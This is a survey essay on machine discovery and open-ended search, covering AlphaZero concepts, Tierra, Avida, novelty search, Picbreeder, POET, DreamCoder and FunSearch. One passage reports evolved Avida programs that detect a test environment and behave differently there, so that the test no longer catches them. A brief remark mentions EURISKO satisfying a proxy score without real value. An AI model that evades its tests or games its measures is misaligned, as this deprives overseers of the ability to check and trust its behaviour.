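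It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the specific concepts or just learned to look for the strange moves that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They had a good control for the student network, which improved more with examples of a concept than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. The human experiment lacks that control because no grandmasters studied random positions.

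In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but combining them here was new. The grandmaster called another move from the same concept "not natural".

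The novelty filter is also limited because it measures what AlphaZero's network registers in human games, not what humans know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get a chance to play it.

### Predictions without a preset meaning

In both of these cases, people designed the learning method and the network found the features. Kemaev and colleagues (2025) let a machine work out part of the learning method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Such agents usually learn to predict something that helps them improve, such as how much reward will follow an action, and a human designer decides what they predict. An earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had already tried to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions.

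Oh and colleagues gave each agent extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, took in the agent's predictions and rewards and determined how the agent should change its behaviour and predictions. At first the meta-network was random, so the agents learned nothing useful. Many agents then trained in parallel, each in its own environment, and the program adjusted the meta-network in the direction that would have improved their performance. The extra outputs gradually acquired a use because some ways of filling them helped agents learn.

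Oh and colleagues discovered their first learning rule, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari games. It also worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used in its training. They then added these collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, and report that the discovered rules beat many human-designed ones across their benchmarks. Training on more, and more varied, environments produced better rules.

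Training Disco57 and Disco103 took a lot of computing. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up, reports about 600 million steps in each game for Disco57, or 34.2 billion in all, and 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores for Disco103.

Oh and colleagues found that some of the blank outputs had come to predict large rewards, and others how undecided the agent would be in the near future. An observer can understand both in ordinary terms, without new concepts, but nobody had told the agents to predict either one.

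Designers still set the outer limits. According to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), the released agent has 600 blank outputs and a conventional prediction of future reward. The released rule is also fixed, so it doesn't change as a new agent fills its outputs.

A discovered rule can also behave in ways that nobody chose. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 with partners that were learning at the same time. Disco103 behaved differently from MAPPO, a human-designed method for groups of agents, and varying the learning rate and amount of randomness across 432 runs did not account for the difference. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the rule was developed with each agent in its own environment.

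### When networks stop learning

Backpropagation can also lose its ability to build features. Psychologists noticed this in small networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed how severe the loss could be in modern networks.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on. It trained on 1,200 images for each pair, going through them 250 times. On early pairs, it classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as a network with no hidden features, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder. This decline is different from forgetting, because the network was always tested on the pair it had just studied.

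A simulated ant trained to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, improved for about 3 million steps. Then its performance collapsed, although its environment had not changed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

Most of the ant network's units had become dormant, and others had become so similar to one another that they added little. The third step of backpropagation helps explain why dormant units may not recover. In many modern networks, when a unit's weighted input is negative, its output and the slope of its response curve are both zero. If that happens for every input, all the unit's corrections are zero and it stays dormant.

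Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, measures how much each unit contributes to the next layer and occasionally replaces one of the least useful with a new random unit. In one network, it replaced a unit in a 512-unit layer about once every 200 corrections. The new unit starts with no influence on the output, so it doesn't disturb what the network has learned, and the program protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. Samuel's program similarly swapped poor terms for others from its reserve list, but continual backpropagation adds random units that training can then shape.

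The method kept networks learning in all the main experiments. Dohare and colleagues conclude that long-term learning needs a continuing source of randomness, but their results are a little less clear-cut. A penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept the image network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, though the penalty alone did less well for the ant. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* has since examined a related question for Disco103 by resetting, freezing or transplanting the memory that the rule builds up over an agent's lifetime.

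In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare trained networks with ones from the Picbreeder experiment and argue that a network can also have poor features when its output is perfect.

### What the designers had fixed

In one sense, all these networks searched a fixed space. Designers chose the inputs, units and connections, which determined every possible setting of the weights before training began. The modular-addition network had 512 hidden units throughout training. Anyone with the final weights could write out what each unit computed from the inputs, so the new features were definable primitives, and the objection that a universal language already contains them applies here too. Adding hidden units to the garden controller, however many, would not let it detect frost.

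But the designers had not supplied a list of features, and for most problems they couldn't have. A single unit with 20 inputs has 20 incoming weights and a constant. If each of these 21 numbers had only ten possible values, there would be 10²¹ possible units. Barron's 10,000 adjustable units can come from anywhere in that collection, whereas a designer with a fixed list has to pick 10,000 before seeing the problem. Training is useful because it can find good units without trying them all.

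Loss of plasticity most clearly shows the difference between the fixed space a network searches and the features it can use. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise 100 kinds of image, adding five at a time. They compared it with a network of the same design that they retrained from scratch each time they added new kinds. The continually trained network did better at first, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Both networks had the same inputs and possible weights, so the better solution was still in the continually trained network's space, but training no longer reached it.

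## Artificial evolution and search without a goal, 1991 to 2026

Long before researchers measured the loss of plasticity in modern neural networks, people who evolved programs ran into a similar problem. Their populations improved for a while and then leveled off, and some came to suspect that the goals they had set were part of the cause.

In most simulations of evolution, the programmer decides what counts as success and the simulator copies the organisms that succeed. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) called such simulations "dead ended, not alive", because their organisms can't develop ways of living that the programmer hasn't allowed for. He tried to simulate evolution without a goal, using programs that copied themselves and competed for space.

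### Programs that copied themselves

Ray's system, Tierra, is a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program in it has its own simulated processor, and the programs take turns to run. Ray wrote the first program by hand. Its 80 instructions found the program's beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied the program into it. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and the most error-prone. Random errors occurred during copying, and bits elsewhere in memory occasionally flipped. Tierra did not score the programs, but those that copied themselves quickly and avoided deletion left more descendants.

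Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks it. Ray therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which programs found places in memory by pattern instead of by address. For example, a call followed by the pattern 0011 led to the nearest 1100, which might be inside another program. A program could write only in its own memory but could read and run its neighbours' code.

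The first program marked the start of its copying routine with 1100 and its own end with 1110. A single flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation treated the start of its copying routine as the end of the whole program, calculated its length as 45, and produced an offspring of 45 instructions with no copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but its search for 1100 led to a neighbour's copying routine, which it ran to copy itself. This parasite competed strongly because it had so little to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop.

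Other programs changed in turn, and some with 79 instructions were immune to the parasites. When Ray put a parasite between two of these programs, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the original program. Hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining populations consisted of close relatives. Programs that could reproduce only in groups then appeared in these populations, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

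Ray had not designed the parasites, but he must have been somewhat prepared for them. He knew that the operating system would determine whether relations such as host and parasite were possible, and he let programs run one another's code. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg have since concluded that parasites appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators. Someone who knows this should expect a parasite in any new system like Tierra, but probably couldn't predict how it would work.

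### A plateau, and a way to measure it

Ray thought that evolving code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation. But runs of Tierra eventually stopped producing new kinds of program or cycled among old ones. In 2003, Russell Standish reported finding no growth in the complexity of Tierra's programs, which he measured by their information content. In *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, Taylor calls Tierra's environment very impoverished. The programs could exploit only memory, processor time and one another.

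To say that evolution has stopped, though, a researcher has to decide what counts as new. In the early 1990s, the philosopher Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard proposed a statistic based on survival instead of an observer's taste. The researcher chooses which components to track, such as genotypes in a simulation. A component's *activity* is the number of time steps in which it has been present. Some components last a long time by luck, so the researcher also runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system in which survival is random. If hardly any component in the shadow exceeds an activity of 20, one that reaches 50 in the real system has probably lasted because it is useful.

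For each run, new activity measures how much is just passing the threshold, and total activity adds up the counts of everything present. If nothing new passes, there is no adaptive evolution. If new components keep passing, evolution is bounded when total activity levels off and unbounded when it keeps growing.

In the late 1990s, Bedau, Packard and colleagues found the unbounded pattern in the fossil record, where they counted families of organisms, but not in the artificial systems they tested. One of those systems was Evita, a relative of Tierra with little interaction between programs and no parasites, so its result is weaker evidence about Tierra itself. The fossil and artificial data also differ in kind, because nobody can run a neutral shadow of the history of life and a family is a much bigger unit than a genotype.

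At least one artificial system has since passed the test. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, describes Geb, Alastair Channon's world of simulated agents that evolve by competing with one another. The statistics put Geb in the unbounded class, but observers found it increasingly hard to see what behaviours had evolved. Another speaker, David Ackley, objected that researchers must choose the components before they start, so they would miss the appearance of a new kind of unit, as when single cells first formed bodies. He considered such transitions the most important part of open-ended evolution. Banzhaf and colleagues add that the few models that have passed are still far from the diversity and complexity of nature. The statistics seem more useful for detecting a plateau than for ruling one out.

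### Rewarding the simpler functions

Avida, a successor to Tierra, reintroduced goals by giving programs extra processing time for carrying out logical operations on numbers that the simulator supplies. Each program can use only its own memory, so parasites like Ray's can't arise. In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution could produce a complicated function.

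The experiment rewarded nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, returns "yes" when two inputs are the same, the opposite of the garden controller's fan rule. Avida's only built-in logical instruction is "not both", and building EQU requires using it at least five times. The rewards rose with difficulty, from doubling a program's speed for the simplest functions to multiplying it by 32 for EQU. The starting program could copy itself but performed none of the nine functions.

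EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none. Populations still evolved EQU when the experimenters withheld the reward for any one simpler function, so no particular one was essential. Fitness also didn't rise at every step. In the lineage they traced most closely, the last mutation before EQU appeared was harmful, and undoing it destroyed EQU.

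The simpler functions served as *stepping stones*, intermediate results that make a later one reachable. If only EQU is rewarded, selection has no reason to favor the steps leading to it. Lenski and colleagues knew that EQU can be built from simpler logic functions, so they could reward those too. For most difficult problems, nobody knows which intermediate results to reward.

### Surprises in fixed worlds

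EQU was on the experimenters' list from the start, but many functions that nobody anticipated have evolved in worlds just as closed as Avida. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose simulations evolved something they hadn't expected.

One came from Ofria, who wanted to keep Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then rose again. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test never caught them. Ofria then made the test inputs random, as in the main environment. Programs evolved that used the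 random inputs to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

In another case, Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved walking patterns for a simulated six-legged robot. Their algorithm kept the best pattern it found for each combination of how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the algorithm found a pattern in which the robot flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows.

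Neither case involved a new primitive. The instructions, the joints and the simulated physics were there from the start, and a patient enough person could have worked out both results from them. Cully's robot also shows that finding a surprising result can depend on which solutions the algorithm keeps. An algorithm that kept only the fastest walker would probably have discarded the elbow-walker.

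### Looking for novelty instead of the goal

Rewarding progress toward a goal can mislead a search. Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with a simulated robot in a maze. If one corridor ends at a wall just beside the exit, and the real route first leads away from the exit, a search that rewards robots for finishing close to the exit will keep those that enter the dead end and discard any that set off along the real route.

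Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the distance to the exit and works like this:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it ends up.
2. Find the 15 nearest end points among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. The robot's novelty is its average distance from them.
3. Breed from the most novel robots, and add sufficiently novel end points to the archive.
4. Stop if a robot happens to reach the exit.

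A robot that finished in the crowded dead end might be an average of 2 units from its 15 nearest neighbours, while one that finished in an empty corridor might be 40 units from its own. The second robot reproduces, even if it finished much further from the exit.

On the harder of the two main mazes, novelty search reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the same evolutionary method with distance to the exit as its goal. Novelty search differs from a random walk because it rewards robots for ending up in new places. Robots that keep hitting walls soon run out of new places to reach, so later robots have to steer to score well, and steering also gets them to the exit.

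However, the method depended on two choices by the experimenters. They described a robot's behaviour by its end point, which is what matters in a maze, and they used walls to limit where robots could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search rarely found the exit either, because robots could always reach new end points by wandering farther into empty space. In a world with more room, the search needs another criterion for choosing which novelties to pursue.

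### Breeding pictures

On Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, people made that judgement. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose the most appealing as parents, and got 15 new ones with small changes. Anyone could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it.

A separate small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. The networks began very small, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT changed their weights and occasionally added a neuron or connection. Neurons could use curves such as the sine, which repeats, or the bell curve, which is symmetric.

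Most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors bred thousands of interesting pictures, including butterflies, skulls and cars. The routes to these pictures would have been hard to plan. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one car's ancestry back through a frog and an eye to a face. It also reports that evolution fails when a Picbreeder picture is its only target, although making the algorithm keep a variety of solutions helps.

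That comparison is slightly biased against searching with a goal. Picbreeder's visitors only had to find some picture they liked, while the targeted search had to reproduce one particular picture. Any successful lineage also looks like a series of lucky accidents in hindsight. And gradient descent, which does have a target, can copy one of the pictures almost exactly if it starts with a suitable network.

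### One skull, two networks

Kumar and colleagues used such copies to compare how networks produced by the two kinds of search work internally. They took a skull from Picbreeder, rearranged its network into regular layers without changing what it computed, and trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Every hidden neuron in both networks also has a value at every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too.

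The Picbreeder network has only 24 distinct internal patterns. Symmetry appears early and continues through its layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides don't match consistently until the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas a similar change in the trained network smears the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's structure unified and factored, and the trained network's structure fractured and entangled.

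They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and everything later was built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing in the process favored establishing the symmetry first.

As with the network that learned multiplication, this network might look messy because it is being described in the wrong terms. Kumar and colleagues checked this by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the difference remained. Other limits are harder to address. They analysed three pictures in depth, all bred by people, who tend to like symmetry. Besides the presence of a target, the two searches differed in that one grew a small network under human selection and the other used a network of fixed size. An older experiment suggests that growth alone isn't enough,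 because when NEAT had a Picbreeder image as its target, it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals.

The paper openly extends its argument from skulls to large language models by analogy. Its evidence about language models is mostly odd behaviour, such as GPT-3 adding up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but its answers don't show whether its internal representations had become better organised or it had just seen more examples.

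Two later studies weaken the idea that clean structure requires a search without a goal. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, trained new weights by gradient descent, and got partly symmetrical internal patterns. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made it tidier. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not make it tidier. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

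Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal patterns. They trained the first network both to draw the picture and to be easy to compress, which favours regular patterns, and its version of a Picbreeder butterfly was visibly more orderly. They then tried the method on division modulo 97, which is related to the addition problem that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. The network generalised in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps, not counting the computation needed to train the second network. Lehman and Stanley worked on both this paper and the one about the skull. They had earlier hinted that an open-ended search might be necessary, but now suggest that gradient descent with the right extra pressure may be enough.

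### Obstacle courses that change with the walker

Picbreeder needed people to choose what to pursue next. In 2019, Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley automated that part with POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. It trains a simulated two-legged walker on courses with stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. It starts with one nearly flat course, and every course has its own controller, a neural network that moves the legs. POET then repeats three operations:

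1. It copies courses whose controllers are doing well and alters the obstacles a little. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing controllers, and prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
2. It trains each controller on its own course.
3. It tries controllers on one another's courses, and replaces a controller if an outsider does better.

The third operation sometimes helped indirectly, in ways that would have been hard to plan. On flat ground, one controller learned to shuffle forward on a bent knee, which worked well enough that further training didn't improve it. A copy was moved to a course with small stumps, where it learned to stand up to get over them. When the upright walker returned to the flat course, it beat the shuffler.

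Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had created and solved, and used the same training method to train new controllers directly on them. Direct training failed on the difficult courses. Controllers often learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. Training controllers on a flat course that gradually became more like the target also failed for the hardest courses.

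The test favours POET because it used courses that POET was already known to solve. Direct training may be able to solve other courses that POET would never reach. Still, the test shows that training directly on a course can fail even when the same training method and the same kind of network can reach a solution indirectly.

### Notes that outlived their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026) argues that POET still has a goal fixed in advance, completing the course. It describes a simulated world without such a goal, where the agents run on a language model. Each run begins with 20 agents on a grid of 50 × 50 squares. They look for food, can give or steal energy, have offspring, and live for at most 100 time steps. They can leave notes, which others can read, edit and extend even after the writer dies. In one run, early notes about meeting other agents led to proposals for cooperation and eventually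 to a formal scheme for sharing energy.

A second language model scored how novel each note was compared with all earlier ones and traced which notes had built on which. In the main version, where food was scarce, 0.21% of notes were highly novel, compared with 1.06% in a version with plentiful food and a longer memory. But the longest chain of notes, each building on the last, averaged 175 notes in the main version and 102 in the other. Notes in the main version were also more complex in wording and grammar. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty does not accumulate unless new notes build on earlier ones.

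The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the runs differed greatly in length. Populations with scarce food lasted 1,671 time steps on average, and those with plentiful food lasted 419. Dividing average chain length by average run length gives about 0.10 links per step with scarce food and 0.24 with plentiful food, so chains may have grown faster with plentiful food until the population died out. Short runs also make it easier for a note to count as novel, since there are fewer earlier notes to compare it with.

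In a more convincing version of the experiment, agents could write notes but couldn't see any. These populations lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average, yet their chains stayed short. This was almost inevitable, since an agent can't extend a note without seeing it, but it does show that time alone doesn't produce long chains. Each version had only five runs, and a language model made all the judgements about novelty.

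### Which kinds of novelty appeared

Three classes of novelty, which Taylor adapted from Banzhaf and colleagues, help to compare these systems. Exploratory novelty fits the observer's model, expansive novelty requires changing the model but not its concepts, and transformational novelty requires a new concept. The classification depends on which concepts the observer starts with, so the table lists them.

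| System | Result | Concepts the observer begins with | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Programs that use a neighbour's copying routine | Self-copying programs, parasites in nature | Expansive |
| Avida | EQU | The nine logic functions | Exploratory |
| Novelty search | A route to the exit | The maze and positions in it | Exploratory |
| Picbreeder | A picture of a car | Abstract patterns, ordinary objects | Expansive |
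| POET | A way to cross a harder course | Walking, the listed obstacles | Exploratory |
| TerraLingua | A scheme for sharing energy | Short notes, human institutions | Expansive |

An observer who had never heard of parasites would have to call Tierra's first parasite transformational. Banzhaf and colleagues judge later parasites against the observer's current model, which by then includes parasites. Taylor judges them against the observer's initial model, so they stay in the same class as the first. The two also disagree about whether a steady supply of exploratory novelty counts as open-ended. Taylor says it does, because a fixed space can be too large to exhaust. On the stricter view of Banzhaf and colleagues, the exploratory results in the table would not count however long they kept coming.

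Taylor thinks the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial systems have come from physical devices, such as the evolved radio. A physical part has many properties, as the tracks on Layzell's board did, whereas an instruction in Avida does one thing. Software can also produce novelty by combining parts so that they do something none of them does alone, as instructions do in a program. Taylor also suggests letting an evolving system draw on the internet, which would at least give it more to work with than memory and processor time.

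### What the searches needed

Of these experiments, Avida's gives the clearest evidence for stepping stones, because Lenski and colleagues changed only the rewards. POET's developers made a similar check by switching off transfers between courses, and the system then failed to solve any of the hardest ones. Lenski's team could pick EQU's components as stepping stones in advance, whereas POET had to keep a collection of walkers because the only way to tell whether one would help on another course was to try it there.

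A search therefore has to keep things before their uses are known, and this is the best argument for diversity. Earle and colleagues tested it by rerunning Picbreeder with vision-language models, which can interpret pictures, in place of the visitors. They measured how much the published pictures varied in appearance. The human collection scored 0.681. When every session used the same model with the same instructions, the score was 0.614, hardly better than the 0.612 for random choices. The models repeatedly returned to the same pictures and published dozens of near-copies. With 1,000 different personalities written into the instructions, the score rose to 0.665.

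More variety was not always better. Between 10% and 20% of the pictures from large sets of personalities were unrecognisable noisy patterns, which raised one of the diversity scores above the human level. Randomising some of the models' choices also made the pictures more varied, but less sharp. Human visitors seem both to have wanted different things and to have recognised promising pictures.

The case for changing environments rests more on argument. Taylor points out that if the standard of success never changes, evolution must stop once every organism meets it as well as it can. Better ways of mutating may help a population escape a dead end, but they can't give it new challenges. Other organisms can provide those challenges. In Tierra, each parasite changed the conditions for its hosts, but evolution still reached a plateau. POET changes its courses constantly, but tests of it don't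 separate the effect of changing the courses from the effect of keeping many walkers.

Novelty search fits Taylor's argument even though the maze never changed. The standard for judging robots did change, because an end point scored low once the archive held many robots that had finished there.

Not everyone accepts that a changing world is necessary. At the York workshop, as Taylor and colleagues report, Nathaniel Virgo suggested that computer evolution might need only larger search spaces, richer measures of success, larger populations, weaker selection and more computing time. None of the experiments above was large enough to rule that out.

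## Programs that enlarge their own language, 2018 to 2026

AM stalled when its definitions grew too long. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) keeps its programs short by turning recurring pieces of code into new instructions. An earlier version appeared in 2018.

### Solve, compress, dream

DreamCoder starts with a set of problems and a small programming language. One problem might consist of several lists of numbers, each next to a sorted version, and DreamCoder has to write a program that turns the first into the second. It repeats a cycle of three phases:

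1. **Waking.** DreamCoder tries out programs for each problem, beginning with those that a neural network rates as most likely, and keeps up to five that work.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for pieces that the working programs have in common. It adds a piece to its library as a new function if this shortens the total, meaning the library plus all the programs rewritten with it.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network to guess, from a problem's examples, which functions the solution will use. Half the training problems come from waking. DreamCoder makes up the other half by writing random programs with its library, so a richer library also gives the network richer practice.

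Abstraction requires rewriting programs to expose what they have in common, not just searching for repeated text. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from each. Both go through a list and change each item, but neither contains this procedure as a separate piece, so DreamCoder has to rewrite both programs until the common part stands alone. In this case there are about 10^14 possible rewritings, which would take centuries to list, so DreamCoder represents them all in a compact data structure that takes minutes to compute. The piece it finds is *map*, a standard programming function that applies any operation to every item in a list.

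Each new function adds choices to the search, as the eleventh symbol did in the earlier calculation. Dreaming is needed because it trains the network to steer the search away from most of those choices.

### Sorting a list

In one experiment, DreamCoder worked on 109 list problems and built about 20 new functions. It learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and used both to find the *n*th largest. After six cycles, it found a program that sorts a list by taking the *n*th largest number for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program has five function calls, and the search for it took less than ten minutes. Written in the starting language, it has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

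That comparison overstates the library's benefit. The trained network also guided the ten-minute search, and the ten minutes exclude the training, which typically takes about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The estimate also applies to one particular program, translated call by call from the library version, and the starting language may well allow a shorter way to sort. Correcting for both would still leave a very large gap. Ellis and colleagues' brute-force baseline tested up to 400 million programs a day, and at that rate it would test about 10^83 programs in 10^72 years. Finding a sorting program half as long might require testing only the square root of that number, but the search would still take about 10^30 years.

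Experiments with parts of DreamCoder switched off are better evidence. The full system solved nearly all the new problems in drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, but no version without the library step or the network solved more than 60%. In text editing, where a typical task is to turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the test problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem.

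DreamCoder also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, starting from arithmetic and general operations on lists. It built the basics of vector algebra and a general inverse-square formula, which it used for Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. But Ellis and colleagues had chosen the laws and supplied numbers that obeyed each one, so DreamCoder had to find a formula connecting the quantities but didn't have to work out which quantities to measure.

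DreamCoder could change its library and its network, but not the problems, the starting instructions or the rules for scoring programs and functions. In the test that gave it the least to start with, it had little more than a few instructions from the Lisp of 1959 and a way for functions to call themselves. It rebuilt many standard tools of modern programming, but this took about a year of processor time. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI.

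### A faster way to find shared code

The abstraction phase became a bottleneck, because the number of rewritings grows very quickly with the size of the programs. Stitch, a tool that Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022) present in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, builds the new function directly. In a simplified version of their example, three programs contain these expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
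- 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*)
- 3 + *x* × (2 + 1)

All three have the form 3 + *a* × *b*. Stitch starts with an unfinished pattern such as "3 + something", finds every place where it fits, and fills the gap step by step. Filling a gap never makes the pattern fit in more places, so Stitch can calculate the most that any finished version could save. If that is less than the best saving found so far, it drops the pattern. For example, "2 + something" matches only two expressions, each three symbols long, so no function that begins this way can save more than six symbols.

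Naming 3 + *a* × *b* as a function replaces three symbols with one in each expression, which saves six in all. The definition takes five, so the net saving is one symbol.

Bowers and colleagues found that Stitch ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction step, used about a hundredth of the memory and produced libraries of at least comparable quality. It handled collections of a few hundred programs in minutes or less, while the older method could not handle even the simplest of these collections. However, Stitch speeds up only the compression, so something else has to write the programs first. Shared structure can also stay hidden, as *map* did, until somebody rewrites the programs. Stitch can extend the library, but the original language, the collection of programs and the goal of compression are fixed.

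### Does a new function earn its place?

Cao and Yang define a new primitive as useful if it gives a net reduction in length across a family of tasks and makes at least one previously unsolvable task solvable. DreamCoder is a good test of this definition. The reduction is hard to measure because an unsolved task counts as infinitely long.

Suppose a system has solved two tasks with programs of 10 and 12 symbols and can't solve a third. With a new primitive, the three programs take 7, 8 and 9 symbols. The unsolved task makes the old total infinite, so the primitive passes even if its definition takes a million symbols. An obvious fix is to compare only the tasks solved both before and after. Their total falls from 22 to 15, so the definition must now take fewer than seven symbols.

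Under the repair, a primitive with a ten-symbol definition would fail, even though it made the third task solvable. DreamCoder has the same limitation because it adds a function only if the function shortens programs it has already found. DreamCoder could learn a function for the *n*th largest number before it could sort only because that function was already useful for something easier.

The repair also doesn't account for tasks that the system loses. A larger vocabulary can slow the search so much that the system can no longer solve some old tasks within its budget. A primitive could still pass if adding it let the system solve one new task but lose five old ones. It would fail under Cao and Yang's original wording, because the new total would be infinite. A repaired test therefore needs a third condition, perhaps that the system gains more tasks than it loses.

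### When the present score misses the value

No adjustment of this kind solves what Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. Sometimes verification is only slow. Everyone may agree on what a successful drug would do, but the trial takes years. The problem is harder when the current verifier can't detect a concept's value at all. Entropy is one of their examples, since much of its value became clear only through the theories and technologies people later built with it.

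A small version of this could happen in DreamCoder. If it worked only on sorting and filtering lists and came across the formula for multiplying two vectors, it would leave the formula out of its library because the formula wouldn't shorten any of its programs. Nothing in the list problems would indicate that the formula is valuable for the physics problems.

Cao and Yang suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts for longer and judging them by proxy measures, such as compression, until real results are available. But each extra concept slows the search, and a system can learn to satisfy the proxy without producing anything of value, as EURISKO's H59 did.

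They also sort systems into four levels of autonomy:

| Level | Vocabulary | Verifier | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed | No automatic feedback; people judge the answers | A chatbot answering a question |
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed, but scores repeated attempts | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| 2 | Grows within a domain that people supply | Supplied from outside | DreamCoder, Stitch |
| 3 | The system invents concepts and reuses them across domains | The system revises it | None so far |

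A single ladder is a little misleading, because a system could change its verifier without gaining vocabulary, or the reverse. Cao and Yang also plot the two separately, which works better. Level 2 is a mixed group because it includes automated research systems that propose experiments and write papers, and a new research idea isn't necessarily a reusable building block like a library function.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, put less weight on a growing vocabulary. They define open-endedness as the capacity to search everything that a minimal set of primitives can produce by given rules for combining them. Even a small set can produce infinitely many things if the rules apply to their own results. For them, progress means a smaller, more reusable set that can produce more. They also write of expanding what can be produced by discovering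 new primitives, but a primitive that can be defined from existing ones, such as DreamCoder's *n*th-largest function, could already be produced from the start.

### New results from a fixed language

Cao and Yang acknowledge that most headline discoveries have come from levels 0 and 1. DreamCoder mainly rediscovered things people already knew, whereas Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which has no procedure for enlarging its language, found a new result.

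The result concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to zero. Points are added coordinate by coordinate, modulo 3, so a total of 3 counts as 0. In one dimension, 0 + 1 + 2 gives zero, so a cap set can contain at most two of the three points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and about 10^1,975 possible collections.

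*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) explains that FunSearch searches for a function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching these collections directly. A fixed program adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a forbidden triple, and the size of the final set is the function's score. A language model keeps writing new versions of the function. One version produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024).

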